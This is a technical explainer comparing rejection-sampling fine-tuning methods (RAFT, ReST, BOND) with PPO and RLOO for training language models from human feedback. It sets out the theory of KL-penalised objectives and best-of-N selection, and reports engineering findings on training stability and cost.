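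Training for too long on a small set of selected replies causes overfitting. Dong and colleagues made two passes over each batch of these replies. Singh and colleagues trained until the reward on held-out problems stopped improving. Gulcehre and colleagues lowered the learning rate each time they tightened the selection, because stricter selection left fewer examples.

Finally, the developer must decide whether to train on top replies from earlier rounds and on human-written examples. At first, Meta trained each version of Llama 2-Chat only on replies from the version before it. After the third version lost some abilities, the team added top replies from all earlier versions. Gulcehre and colleagues kept the original human translations in the training set to stop the model drifting too far. Singh and colleagues left out human solutions because they may be hard to obtain and are not always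 the best examples to learn from.

To control drift more tightly, a developer can subtract PPO's KL penalty from each reply's score before ranking the replies. This requires running the reference model on every reply. When Dong and colleagues tried it, larger penalties kept the model closer to its starting point but lowered its final reward.

### From a single pass to every batch

The published variants fall along a scale according to how many replies they collect before updating the model that writes them.

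| Variant | Replies per sampling step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass (RFT) | All of them | Train once and stop |
| ReST | 16 million in the translation test | Train several times with a rising threshold, then optionally resample |
| ReST-EM | 240,000 for the mathematics problems | Retrain the base model, then resample |
| RAFT | 16,384 to 65,536 | Continue training the current model, then resample |
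| Online RAFT | 4,096 | Take a few gradient steps, then resample |

"Expert iteration" is a broader name for the repeated versions, although the original method found its training examples by tree search. The names also overlap because several papers present other methods as special cases of their own. Gulcehre and colleagues call RAFT a particular case of ReST, Singh and colleagues call it an instance of ReST-EM, and Liu and colleagues treat selecting the top-scoring response as a limiting case of statistical rejection sampling. Because "rejection sampling" may refer to any of these versions, a study that reports results for it needs to state how often it resampled.

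Resampling can help even when the total number of replies stays the same. Singh and colleagues reached 41.9% accuracy on mathematics problems with three rounds of ReST-EM, compared with 40.3% from a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. But more rounds do not always help. On their coding problems, which had a training set about a third as large, test results fell in the second round while training results kept rising. In translation, Gulcehre and colleagues found that a second sampling step raised the reward further, but human raters scored the translations higher after one.

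Rejection sampling begins to resemble PPO when the model generates new replies often. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, drew four replies to each of 1,024 prompts, trained on the best and then resampled. Over several gradient steps on one batch, the model moves slightly away from the version that wrote the replies, so they also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. Only the upper clipping limit matters, because every kept reply counts as good. Adding the ratio without the clipping gave worse results than plain RAFT, which uses neither.

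Clipping acts as a second filter, which excludes some tokens from the update because the policy has already moved far enough on them. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Beyond Importance Sampling*. They note that RAFT and ReST discard replies before optimisation, and propose a smooth gate inside the loss. Whereas RAFT selects by reward, the gate controls how much each sample affects the update based on how far the policy's probability for it has changed.

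### What selection throws away

RLOO and rejection sampling use the scores differently, even when both resample after every batch. For the same four replies, with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, RLOO gives advantages of +0.67, +0.13, −0.40 and −0.40, while rejection sampling in effect gives weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

The update therefore does not directly lower the probability of bad replies. Their probability falls only because the winner's rises and all probabilities must add up to 1. It may not fall at all if a bad reply shares much of its wording with the winner. Suppose all four replies open with the same sentence. In RLOO, the advantages add up to zero, so their effects on that sentence cancel out. Rejection sampling makes the sentence more likely, although it cannot be the reason one reply beat the others. Such chance effects partly average out over many prompts, but they add noise.

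Selection also discards the size of the reward gaps. If the four rewards had been 0.55, 0.51, 0.47 and 0.47, the weights would still be 1, 0, 0 and 0. A near-tie decided by an error in the reward model therefore counts as much as a clear win. Reward-weighted regression, an older method that Singh and colleagues trace to robotics, keeps this information by training on every sample and weighting each one by the exponential of its reward.

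Because rejection sampling ignores the gaps between scores, errors in the scale of the scores do no harm as long as the reward model still ranks the top reply correctly. Dong and colleagues subtracted a constant from their reward model's scores to make PPO more stable, but this does not affect RAFT.

### Training smaller models on a larger model's replies

A model can train on selected replies that another model wrote. For *Llama 2*, Meta drew replies only from its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the best ones. Dong and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small model with a starting reward of −1.23. Training on its own best replies raised the reward to 0.21, and training on the best replies of the larger LLaMA-7B raised it to 0.74. Singh and colleagues likewise found that a smaller version of Google's PaLM 2 learned more from the larger version's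 correct solutions than from its own. The likely reason is that the larger model had solved more of the training problems.

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a more capable teacher. In self-improvement, the model and the reward model provide the whole training signal, and selection shifts probability towards replies the model could already write. A teacher also contributes knowledge and skills that the student lacks. Distillation removes the indirect limit on drift, because the teacher's replies might be ones the student would almost never write.

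PPO usually trains a model on its own replies. If a small model trained on a larger model's highest-scoring replies beats the same small model trained with PPO, the larger model's replies may account for the whole difference, so the result does not show that rejection sampling is a better way to update the model.

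## What theory says about the two updates

Suppose a chat model writes four replies to one prompt, and the reward model scores them 1.3, 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2. The table shows the weight each reply gets from rejection-sampling fine-tuning and from RLOO, which is used here in place of PPO because it needs no critic.

| Score | Weight under selection | Selection weight minus 1/4 | Weight under RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
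| 1.3 | 1 | +0.75 | +0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| −0.2 | 0 | −0.25 | −1.10 |

Both methods then move the model's parameters in the direction

w₁∇log π(y₁|x) + w₂∇log π(y₂|x) + w₃∇log π(y₃|x) + w₄∇log π(y₄|x)

where w is a reply's weight and ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that raises the log-probability of reply y fastest. SFT on human demonstrations follows the same gradient. In this simplified form, the methods differ only in the weights and in how old the replies are when the model trains on them.

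RLOO gives the second reply a positive weight because its reward of 0.9 is above the others' mean of 0.53. The weight with the largest magnitude is the negative one on the worst reply, so this step pushes away from the −0.2 reply more strongly than it pushes toward the 1.3 reply. Selection has no negative weights, but as long as the replies come from the current policy, subtracting 1/4 from every weight works like a baseline and leaves the expected update unchanged. On average, selection therefore has the same effect as the weights in the third column, which push down all three unselected replies equally. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar subtraction to make a related update less noisy. The equivalence fails once the model has taken several steps on the same batch, because the replies then come from an older policy.

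Selection depends only on how a reply's score ranks among the others. If a share F of the model's replies score below a given reply, that reply beats three others with probability F³. Any of the four draws could produce it, so selection acts on average like a policy gradient with a reward of 4F³. The median reply gets 0.5, a reply at the 90th percentile gets 2.9 and the very best gets 4. Best-of-N selection on fresh samples is therefore a form of reinforcement learning with a reshaped reward.

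### The best policy under a KL penalty

PPO's usual aim in RLHF, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, has an exact solution if the policy can be any distribution over replies. *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives the standard derivation. For one prompt, the aim is to choose probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

while adding up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier ν enforces that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

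r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + ν = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) × exp(ν/β − 1)

The last factor is the same for every reply, so it must be the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best reachable policy is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Liu and colleagues' statistical rejection sampling draws from this distribution. To see what β does, suppose the model can write only the four replies above, and the reference model gives each a probability of 25%.

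| Score | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 34% | 59% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 26% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| −0.2 | 16% | 3% | under 0.1% |

As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the optimal policy becomes deterministic, always giving the same top-scoring reply to a given prompt. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats this as a flaw in the objective. More preference data should reduce the need for a penalty, but a deterministic policy is undesirable in a language model.

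Nobody can sample directly from π* for a real chat model. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that sampling even one token from π* would require summing over every possible continuation of the text. So developers have to approximate π* by training or by sampling and filtering.

### Reverse KL, forward KL and diversity

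The formula for π* also shows what PPO's objective measures. Rearranging it gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Since β log Z does not depend on the policy, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) both set out this equivalence. In the four-reply example with β = 0.5, the reference model's penalised reward is 0.63 and the highest possible is 0.87.

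KL divergence is not symmetric. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), averages over replies that the policy writes. SFT minimises the forward KL, KL(q‖π), where q is the distribution of replies that pass a filter. The SFT loss averages −log π(y) over replies drawn from q, whether or not the policy would write them, and equals KL(q‖π) plus a constant.

Suppose the target distribution is 49% concise replies, 49% detailed and 2% muddled, and training can reach only two policies. The narrow policy produces 98% concise, 1% detailed and 1% muddled replies. The broad policy produces 30% concise, 30% detailed and 40% muddled replies.

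| Policy | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| Broad | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Reverse KL is lower for the narrow policy, which has almost lost the detailed style but seldom writes anything bad, while forward KL is lower for the broad policy, which keeps both good styles but writes many muddled replies. Policies trained with reverse KL therefore tend to make fewer errors but vary less than those trained with forward KL. Both divergences are zero when the policy matches the target exactly, so the choice matters only because real models either cannot match the target or stop training before they do.

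The contrast is clearest when a program marks answers right or wrong, because both methods can then have nearly the same target. Suppose the reference model solves a problem in three ways, with probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%. Filtering out the wrong answers leaves the three solutions with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) prove in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that π* approaches this filtered distribution as β approaches zero. At β = 0.1, wrong answers make up only 0.04% of π*.

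But as β shrinks, the reward term dominates PPO's gradient, and at β = 0 a policy that always repeats one correct solution scores the same as a policy that keeps all three. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reverse KL to the filtered distribution is not a usable objective, because it is infinite for any policy that ever gives a wrong answer. The forward KL stays finite. Kruszewski and colleagues place PPO and GRPO on the reverse-KL side and rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the forward-KL side.

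*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) predicts from theory that diversity keeps falling under policy-gradient training without a KL penalty. A penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. As expected, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found in practice one style of solution under reverse KL and several under forward KL.

Rejection sampling can make a model less varied, because forward KL encourages the model to cover the filtered data, and best-of-N filtering narrows those data as N grows. Collapse can also occur when a developer uses forward KL as the penalty for leaving the reference model. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the highest-reward strategy still takes over under this penalty if its lead in reward is large enough relative to β. By the paper's formula, a strategy that starts with a 20%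 share ends with at least 95% once its lead reaches 16β, which is 0.16 when β = 0.01.

Keeping replies to one prompt varied is also different from keeping abilities learned earlier. Forward KL tries to cover everything in its target, but that target contains only the new training data. Fitting it can therefore pull probability away from old behaviour, even though, as Lambert notes, forward KL might seem the safer choice for old abilities. Reinforcement learning can instead shift the replies the model already samples and leave the rest alone. In theory, then, PPO could narrow a model's replies more than SFT does and still cause less forgetting, but experiments are needed to measure the size of each effect.

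### Which prompts get the most weight

For right-or-wrong rewards, let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular algorithms each maximise some increasing function of p, averaged over prompts.

REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, maximises p itself. The rejection-sampling update they study draws M fresh answers to a prompt, averages the gradients of the correct ones and skips the prompt if there are none. The calculus is short:

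∇log p = ∇p / p = Σ over correct y of [π(y|x)/p] ∇log π(y|x)

The fraction π(y|x)/p is the probability of answer y given that the answer is correct. The right-hand side is therefore the average gradient over correct answers, so this update approximately maximises log p. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage is √(p(1−p)), and dividing ∇p by it gives the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p).

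The gradient of each of these updates is ∇p multiplied by a weight. The last two columns apply Davis and Recht's formulas to groups of only four answers.

| Update | Maximises | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.9 | p = 0.1, four answers | p = 0.9, four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | about log p | 10 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | about arcsin(√p) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

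With four sampled answers per prompt, rejection sampling gives a hard prompt about three times the weight of an easy one, and this ratio approaches nine as the number of answers grows. If the model has a probability p = 0.1 of answering the hard prompt correctly, all four answers are wrong 66% of the time, and the prompt then contributes nothing to the update. GRPO gives the two prompts equal weight and gives less to prompts of medium difficulty.

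Researchers disagree about whether these differences matter. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the functions to p itself. With a single prompt, maximising any of the functions is the same problem, and a flexible enough model would reach p = 1 on every prompt whichever function it maximised. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one depends on the task.

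*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for log p, because it is what ordinary supervised learning would maximise. The paper shows that the gradient of log p equals

∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …

where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. REINFORCE keeps only the first term, so it undervalues rare successes that repeated sampling would find. Davis and Recht's argument is strongest for a model that can master every training prompt. A real model has limited capacity and a limited number of training steps, so the weights influence which prompts it learns first and which it never learns.

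The result for rejection sampling depends on averaging within each prompt. Many developers instead pool all the correct answers into one dataset and weight them equally. A prompt that the model answers correctly nine times in ten then supplies nine times as many examples as one it answers correctly one time in ten. This cancels the extra weight that averaging within each prompt gives to hard prompts, and with fresh samples the pooled update maximises p, just as REINFORCE does. A cap on the number of correct answers per problem, such as the limit of ten that Singh and colleagues used, gives an update between the two. Results reported for "rejection sampling" can therefore come from methods that maximise different objectives.

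The result also requires a reward of 0 or 1, whereas a chat model's reward model returns graded scores. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the log p objective to such scores. Its method, TailRL, treats every possible reward threshold as a pass mark and maximises the log-probability of exceeding it, averaged over all thresholds. The gradient is a sum like the one above, with the expected score of the best of k replies in place of pass@k.

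In practice, TailRL divides the credit for each slice of reward equally among the replies that cover it. In the four-reply example, only the top reply covers the slice from 0.9 to 1.3, so it gets all 0.4 points. The top two share the slice from 0.5 to 0.9, and the top three share the slice from −0.2 to 0.5. Subtracting the mean gives weights of +0.46, +0.06, −0.14 and −0.38. TailRL learns from all four replies, as RLOO does, but puts its largest weight on the best reply, as selection does.

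Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL with rewards that a program could compute exactly. With a learned reward model, an unusually high score is more likely to be a mistake, so extra weight on rare high scores would also amplify those mistakes.

### What happens when samples go stale

Davis and Recht assume that the current policy generated every answer, but most rejection-sampling pipelines take many gradient steps on answers from an older version. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, studied this difference with an algorithm they call RE(S), which draws new samples from the current policy every S gradient steps. Each step weights the gradient of a sample's log-probability by the sample's reward, without clipping or correcting for samples from an older policy. RE(1) is ordinary REINFORCE, and RE(S) with a large S resembles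 a round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

With S above 1, the update no longer follows the gradient of average reward. Wang and colleagues show that it follows another objective instead. During each stage between refreshes, the algorithm minimises the forward KL from a fixed target to the current policy. The target is

π_old(a) × μ(a) / (average reward of π_old)

where μ(a) is the average reward of action a. A stage that fits its target perfectly multiplies each action's probability by that action's reward relative to the average. The new policy earns more than the old one, and the next stage starts from there.

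Wang and colleagues proved that, for any fixed S, RE(S) eventually reaches the best policy if it keeps refreshing its samples. After an initial phase, the gap to the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of gradient steps. S affects only the length of the initial phase. In one simulation that began with a fairly good policy, runs with larger S fell behind at first and later caught up.

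Stale samples can even speed up learning when the best action is very rare at the start. One simulation had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.89 and starting probabilities of 0.05%, 10% and 89.95%, which gives an average reward of about 0.891. In this setting, the first gradient step changes the policy's score for an action in proportion to the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The second action's reward is only slightly above average, but the action is much more probable than the best one, so its score rises 16 times as fast.

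RE(1) refreshes its samples after every step, so as the second action's share grows, each update pushes it up more, and it soon crowds out the best action. Escaping that state takes a very long time. With a large S, the target stays fixed for the whole stage. The second action stops growing at about 10.1%, while the target for the best action is 12% above its starting share. Further stages compound that gain until the best action dominates.

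In general, suppose there are K actions and the best one starts with a small probability x. RE(1) needs at least on the order of 1/x^(K−1) steps, while RE(S) with S on the order of 1/x needs at most on the order of (1/x)log(1/x). For three actions and x = 0.001, ignoring constant factors, RE(1) needs at least a million steps and RE(S) needs at most about 7,000.

These proofs cover only a multi-armed bandit, a problem of repeatedly choosing from a fixed list of actions, with a softmax policy that has a separate adjustable score for each action. A language model shares its parameters across all replies and prompts, so raising one reply's probability changes many others. The proofs also use exact average gradients instead of random samples, and they assume that every action has a positive average reward, which excludes a strict filter that gives wrong answers zero reward. They don't cover best-of-N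 selection either, because a reply's weight there depends on which other replies the model drew. The proofs show that staleness is not always harmful, but they don't establish how stale a chat model's samples can safely be.

### How far best-of-N selection moves a model

If a model could learn to reproduce best-of-N sampling perfectly, its distribution would be easy to write down. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive it as follows. Let F(y) be the probability that a reply from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F₋(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of N replies is then y with probability

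F(y)^N − F₋(y)^N

In the four-reply example, best-of-4 sampling returns the best reply 68% of the time, the second-best 25%, the third-best 6% and the worst 0.4%. With β = 0.5, this distribution scores 0.85 on PPO's objective, close to the maximum of 0.87.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, show that best-of-N sampling exactly solves a KL-penalised problem in which β is 1/(N−1) and the reward is essentially log F, the logarithm of a reply's percentile. A larger N therefore means a weaker penalty. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) similarly shows that a broad family of rejection-sampling methods solves the KL-penalised problem with reshaped rewards.

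The logarithm makes avoiding bad replies more important than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises this reward by 2.3, while moving from the 90th to the 99th raises it by only 0.1. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-N sampling harder to exploit than the raw score.

The same formulas limit how far selection can move a model. If the reference model almost never writes the same reply twice, the percentiles of its replies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and best-of-N sampling multiplies the probability of each reply by N × F^(N−1). The KL divergence from the reference model is then log N plus (N−1) times the average of log F among the winners. That average is −1/N, which gives

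log N − (N−1)/N

This expression equals 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 3.17 nats for N = 64. Many earlier papers treated it as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved it is only an upper bound. The bound is far too high when a few replies have most of the probability. In the four-reply example, the true divergence is 0.59 nats for N = 4 and cannot exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats, for any N. For long chat replies, which a model rarely repeats word for word, the bound should be close for moderate N.

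Beirami and colleagues also prove that the best-of-N reply beats a single reply from the reference model at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4 and 98.5% for N = 64. A win here means a higher score from the reward model used to select the reply, so the bound does not apply to human raters' preferences.

### Three rounds of best-of-4

Repeating the procedure multiplies its effect. Suppose a model learns the best-of-4 distribution perfectly, so that each of its replies is as good as the best of four from the original model. The best of four such replies is then as good as the best of 16 original ones, and a third round raises that number to 64. In general, M rounds of best-of-N equal one round of best-of-N^M, as Sessa and colleagues point out.

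With a fixed reward model, three perfect rounds of best-of-4 therefore give the same policy as one perfect round of best-of-64, but use 12 samples per prompt instead of 64. The bound on the KL divergence from the original model rises from 0.64 nats after one round of best-of-4 to 1.84 after two and 3.17 after three, the same as after one round of best-of-64. Repeated rounds with a small N can therefore still move the model a long way.

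Real training falls short of this for several reasons. Four replies and one winner give little information about the full distribution of replies to a prompt, so the model has to generalise from winners on other prompts. Whatever it fails to learn in one round lowers the quality of the candidate replies in the next. If a good but rare kind of reply never appears among the winners, the model becomes less likely to produce it in later rounds. And if the developer retrains the reward model between rounds, the ranking changes, so the rounds no longer combine into one large selection.

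Errors in the reward model cause a different problem, which perfect learning would make worse. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The more replies a developer compares, the more likely the winner's score is too high. Under assumptions that cover best-of-N sampling, they prove that as N grows, true quality either moves steadily in one direction or reverses once. In the harmful case, it rises to a peak and then declines while the reward model's scores keep improving. Three rounds of best-of-4 amount to best-of-64, so they can pass that peak even if a single round does not.

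Soft best-of-N sampling picks one of the N replies at random, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that this limits over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

### Training a model to match best-of-N

Best-of-N distillation (BOND), from Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, builds on these results. Fine-tuning only on the best of each N samples minimises the forward KL from the best-of-N distribution to the policy. BOND adds the reverse KL, whose gradient is a policy gradient with a KL penalty, where the reward is the log of the response's reward percentile. Its loss therefore combines rejection-sampling fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

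Sessa and colleagues tested the mixture of forward and reverse KL on summarising news articles, with a T5 model and N = 8. An equal mixture reduced both divergences and raised the policy's reward percentiles about as much as reverse KL alone, while forward KL alone raised them less. This is direct evidence, at least in that experiment, that supervised training on winners captures only part of what best-of-N sampling offers.

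They also tested repeated rounds on the same task, using N = 2 or 4 and, every 1,000 steps, replacing the model that supplies the comparison replies. The reward kept rising, whereas single-target runs with N = 4, 8 or 16 levelled off. For a given amount of drift, the repeated rounds did about as well as the single-target runs, as the theory predicts.

The practical version, J-BOND, uses N = 2 and needs only three replies per prompt. The current policy writes one, and the anchor, a slowly updated copy of the policy, writes two. The policy trains on the better anchor reply, as in SFT. Its own reply receives a reward of −log 16, or about −2.8, if it scores below both anchor replies, and zero otherwise. This rule is a crude approximation of the log-percentile reward. A reply of median quality scores below both anchor replies a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5,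 which is exactly the log of its percentile. The anchor moves a little towards the policy at every step, so there are no separate rounds.

On Google's Gemma 7B model, J-BOND achieved higher reward than RLOO did at four settings of β, for the same drift. Google also used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 chat models. The comparison with RLOO supports combining the two kinds of update. However, it measured success by the reward model's scores and did not include PPO, so it does not show how either method would perform against PPO with human judges.

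## Engineering studies of stability and cost

PPO has a reputation for being unstable, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning for being simple and cheap to run. Testing PPO's reputation requires a measurable definition of stability. A stable method gives similar results with different random seeds and tolerates moderate changes to its settings. Its reward and reply length do not suddenly collapse, and its KL divergence from the reference model does not keep growing.

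### Signs of an unstable run

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's pipeline for summarising Reddit posts and ran it with four random seeds at each of three model sizes. They used one learning rate throughout and included the failed runs in their results. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. At 1 billion parameters, two runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats, and their summaries won less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

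In these two runs, the reward model is a more likely cause of the failure than PPO, which did increase the penalised reward it was optimising. At 1 billion parameters, the reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, compared with 73% and 77% at the larger sizes. Each seed also had its own SFT model and reward model, so the spread between seeds reflects the whole pipeline, not just PPO.

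In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with plain PPO. Reward rose and the training loss stabilized, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the replies to be better. Three other measures revealed the problem: replies grew longer, the KL divergence rose, and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, fell because the policy had settled into a few fixed patterns.

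PPO can also produce shorter replies than RLOO. In Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue tests, Llama-7B averaged 16.5 tokens per reply after PPO training and 60.6 after RLOO training with four replies per prompt.

Sensitivity to settings is harder to compare because research teams have run PPO with quite different ranges of settings. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) used PPO as the baseline for their related method, KLQ. They found lasting differences between runs with different learning rates, and PPO seemed slightly more sensitive to the learning rate than KLQ. The table compares their PPO settings with those of the other teams.

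| Study | Parameters | Policy learning rate | Replies per batch | Gradient steps per batch | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 billion | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 | 4 per pass | 0.05 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | about 7 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 512 or 2,048 | 2 | 0.03 or 0.10 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1 to 6.9 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 512 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1 billion | 14.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 192 | 4 | 0.05 |

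The highest learning rate is 28 times the lowest. Some of that gap may come from model size, but a result for "PPO" with the settings in one row may not hold with those in another.

### A poor critic

An inaccurate critic can make PPO lower the probability of good tokens and raise that of bad ones, and the risk is greatest at the start of training. Huang and colleagues followed OpenAI in initializing the critic from the reward model, which was trained to score only complete replies and almost always gives negative values on unfinished text. For one summary, its output was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last. If a critic predicted −4.87 early in a reply that eventually scored 0.65, the token at that point would get an advantage of about +5.5 at λ = 1, regardless of its quality.

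Zheng and colleagues trained the critic alone before letting the policy change, which made early training steadier. The critic's starting weights mattered less, since critics initialized from the reward model and from the SFT model led to similar final results.

Developers can also rely less on the critic by raising λ. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data with λ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and each reduction lowered the reward. They argue that when the language model is already fine-tuned, the critic has little noise to remove, so its bias outweighs the benefit of the noise reduction. After the first token of a reply, their SFT model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely token and over 90% on the top 16.

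Brown and colleagues found that 0.95 was close to the best value, although models sometimes learned faster at first with higher values. They note that this conflicts with the finding by Ahmadian's team. Their test used KLQ and a much smaller model, and they describe their runs as noisy, so their result does not overturn the earlier one for PPO. However, the very short replies in Ahmadian's PPO runs suggest that the baseline was working poorly, and the team tried only two learning rates for PPO, compared with three for RLOO and RAFT.

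Neither study favours a low λ.

### Reward scale and the KL penalty

If a developer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves the KL coefficient β unchanged, the KL penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the reward. The critic's squared error grows about a hundredfold, and its gradient can outweigh the policy's when the two share a network. Implementations therefore rescale rewards or advantages, though the two adjustments have different effects.

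Zheng and colleagues found that dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made no real difference. Also subtracting the mean and clipping extreme values stabilized training for a while. But even with a tight limit of 0.3 standard deviations, reply length and KL divergence kept slowly rising, which suggests clipping only delayed the collapse. When Huang and colleagues divided rewards by each batch's standard deviation, the summaries became shorter and won fewer comparisons, but at equal lengths they did about as well as before.

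Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that normalising the advantages had a much larger effect in one setting. They started from plain PPO with a batch size of 64 and added three changes one after another. For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B and scored it with a reward model not used in training. For programming, they trained CodeLlama-34B with a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

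| Version | Dialogue score | Introductory problems solved | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

The programming columns show results on the APPS benchmark, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of five programs works. Plain PPO more than halved the model's score on the introductory problems, and normalisation restored it to its starting level. The paper credits the larger batch with the biggest benefit, which is fair for the gains above the SFT model, but the recovery came from normalisation. On dialogue, all three changes together added only 0.012. A team that tuned PPO only on dialogue would have seen little reason to adopt them, and could then have concluded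 from a programming test that PPO does not work.

The reference model slowly follows the policy, so the penalty limits how fast the policy drifts more than how far. This suits programming, where tests measure correctness almost perfectly and the policy may need to move far. With a learned reward model, the moving reference weakens the protection against over-optimisation, and it barely improved results on dialogue.

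Zheng and colleagues considered it essential to keep a chat model close to a fixed reference model during training. Of the constraints they compared, only a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, kept training stable for long. They recommended the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05, because the entropy bonus was too sensitive to its settings. Anthropic had earlier used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and seen no significant effect, possibly only because the penalty was too weak.

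Their final recipe, PPO-max, combines this penalty with critic pretraining, normalised and clipped rewards, gradient clipping and updates on pretraining text. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps. Human raters preferred the PPO-max model's replies to the SFT model's by 62% to 5% on English prompts about harmful topics, and by 44% to 30% on English requests for help. Zheng's team says it aimed more for stability than for the best final result.

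### Too many steps on one batch

Every gradient step moves the policy further from the version that generated the batch. Clipping is meant to limit this drift, but Ahmadian and colleagues found that in their runs it affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average. When they turned it off for both the policy and the critic, the reward did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly.

They took two gradient steps per batch at a low learning rate, so the policy was unlikely to leave the clipping range. Their result shows that clipping is unnecessary under those conditions, but it may still be needed if a developer takes twenty steps per batch.

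Zheng and colleagues tried a more extreme form of reuse, computing the probability ratios against the reference model for the entire run. They had expected serious harm but saw only some fluctuation late in training. Combined with a KL penalty, this setup was even more stable than the penalty alone, but the final policy was worse, so the added stability may simply reflect that the policy learned less.

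Researchers have since adopted some of these findings but not others. Brown's team took its PPO settings from TRL, a widely used open-source library. These settings include a KL penalty, normalised advantages and four passes over each batch, much as in Huang's reproduction, but λ is still 0.95 despite Ahmadian's result. GRPO removed the critic but kept PPO's clipping.

### Mismatch between generation and training software

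PPO's probability ratio should be 1 before any training, but it won't be if the generation and training programs compute probabilities slightly differently.

Huang and colleagues identified dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network, as one cause. Dropout makes the same model give the same text different probabilities each time. This distorts the ratios and the KL penalty, so they disabled dropout. Another cause, adding filler tokens to the left of a prompt rather than the right, was harmless. It changed their largest reward model's average score by only 0.0005.

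Small errors in token ratios matter more when a method multiplies the ratios across a whole reply. A 1% error per token matters little in PPO, which clips each token's ratio separately, but errors of that size with the same sign compound to a factor of about 145 over 500 tokens.

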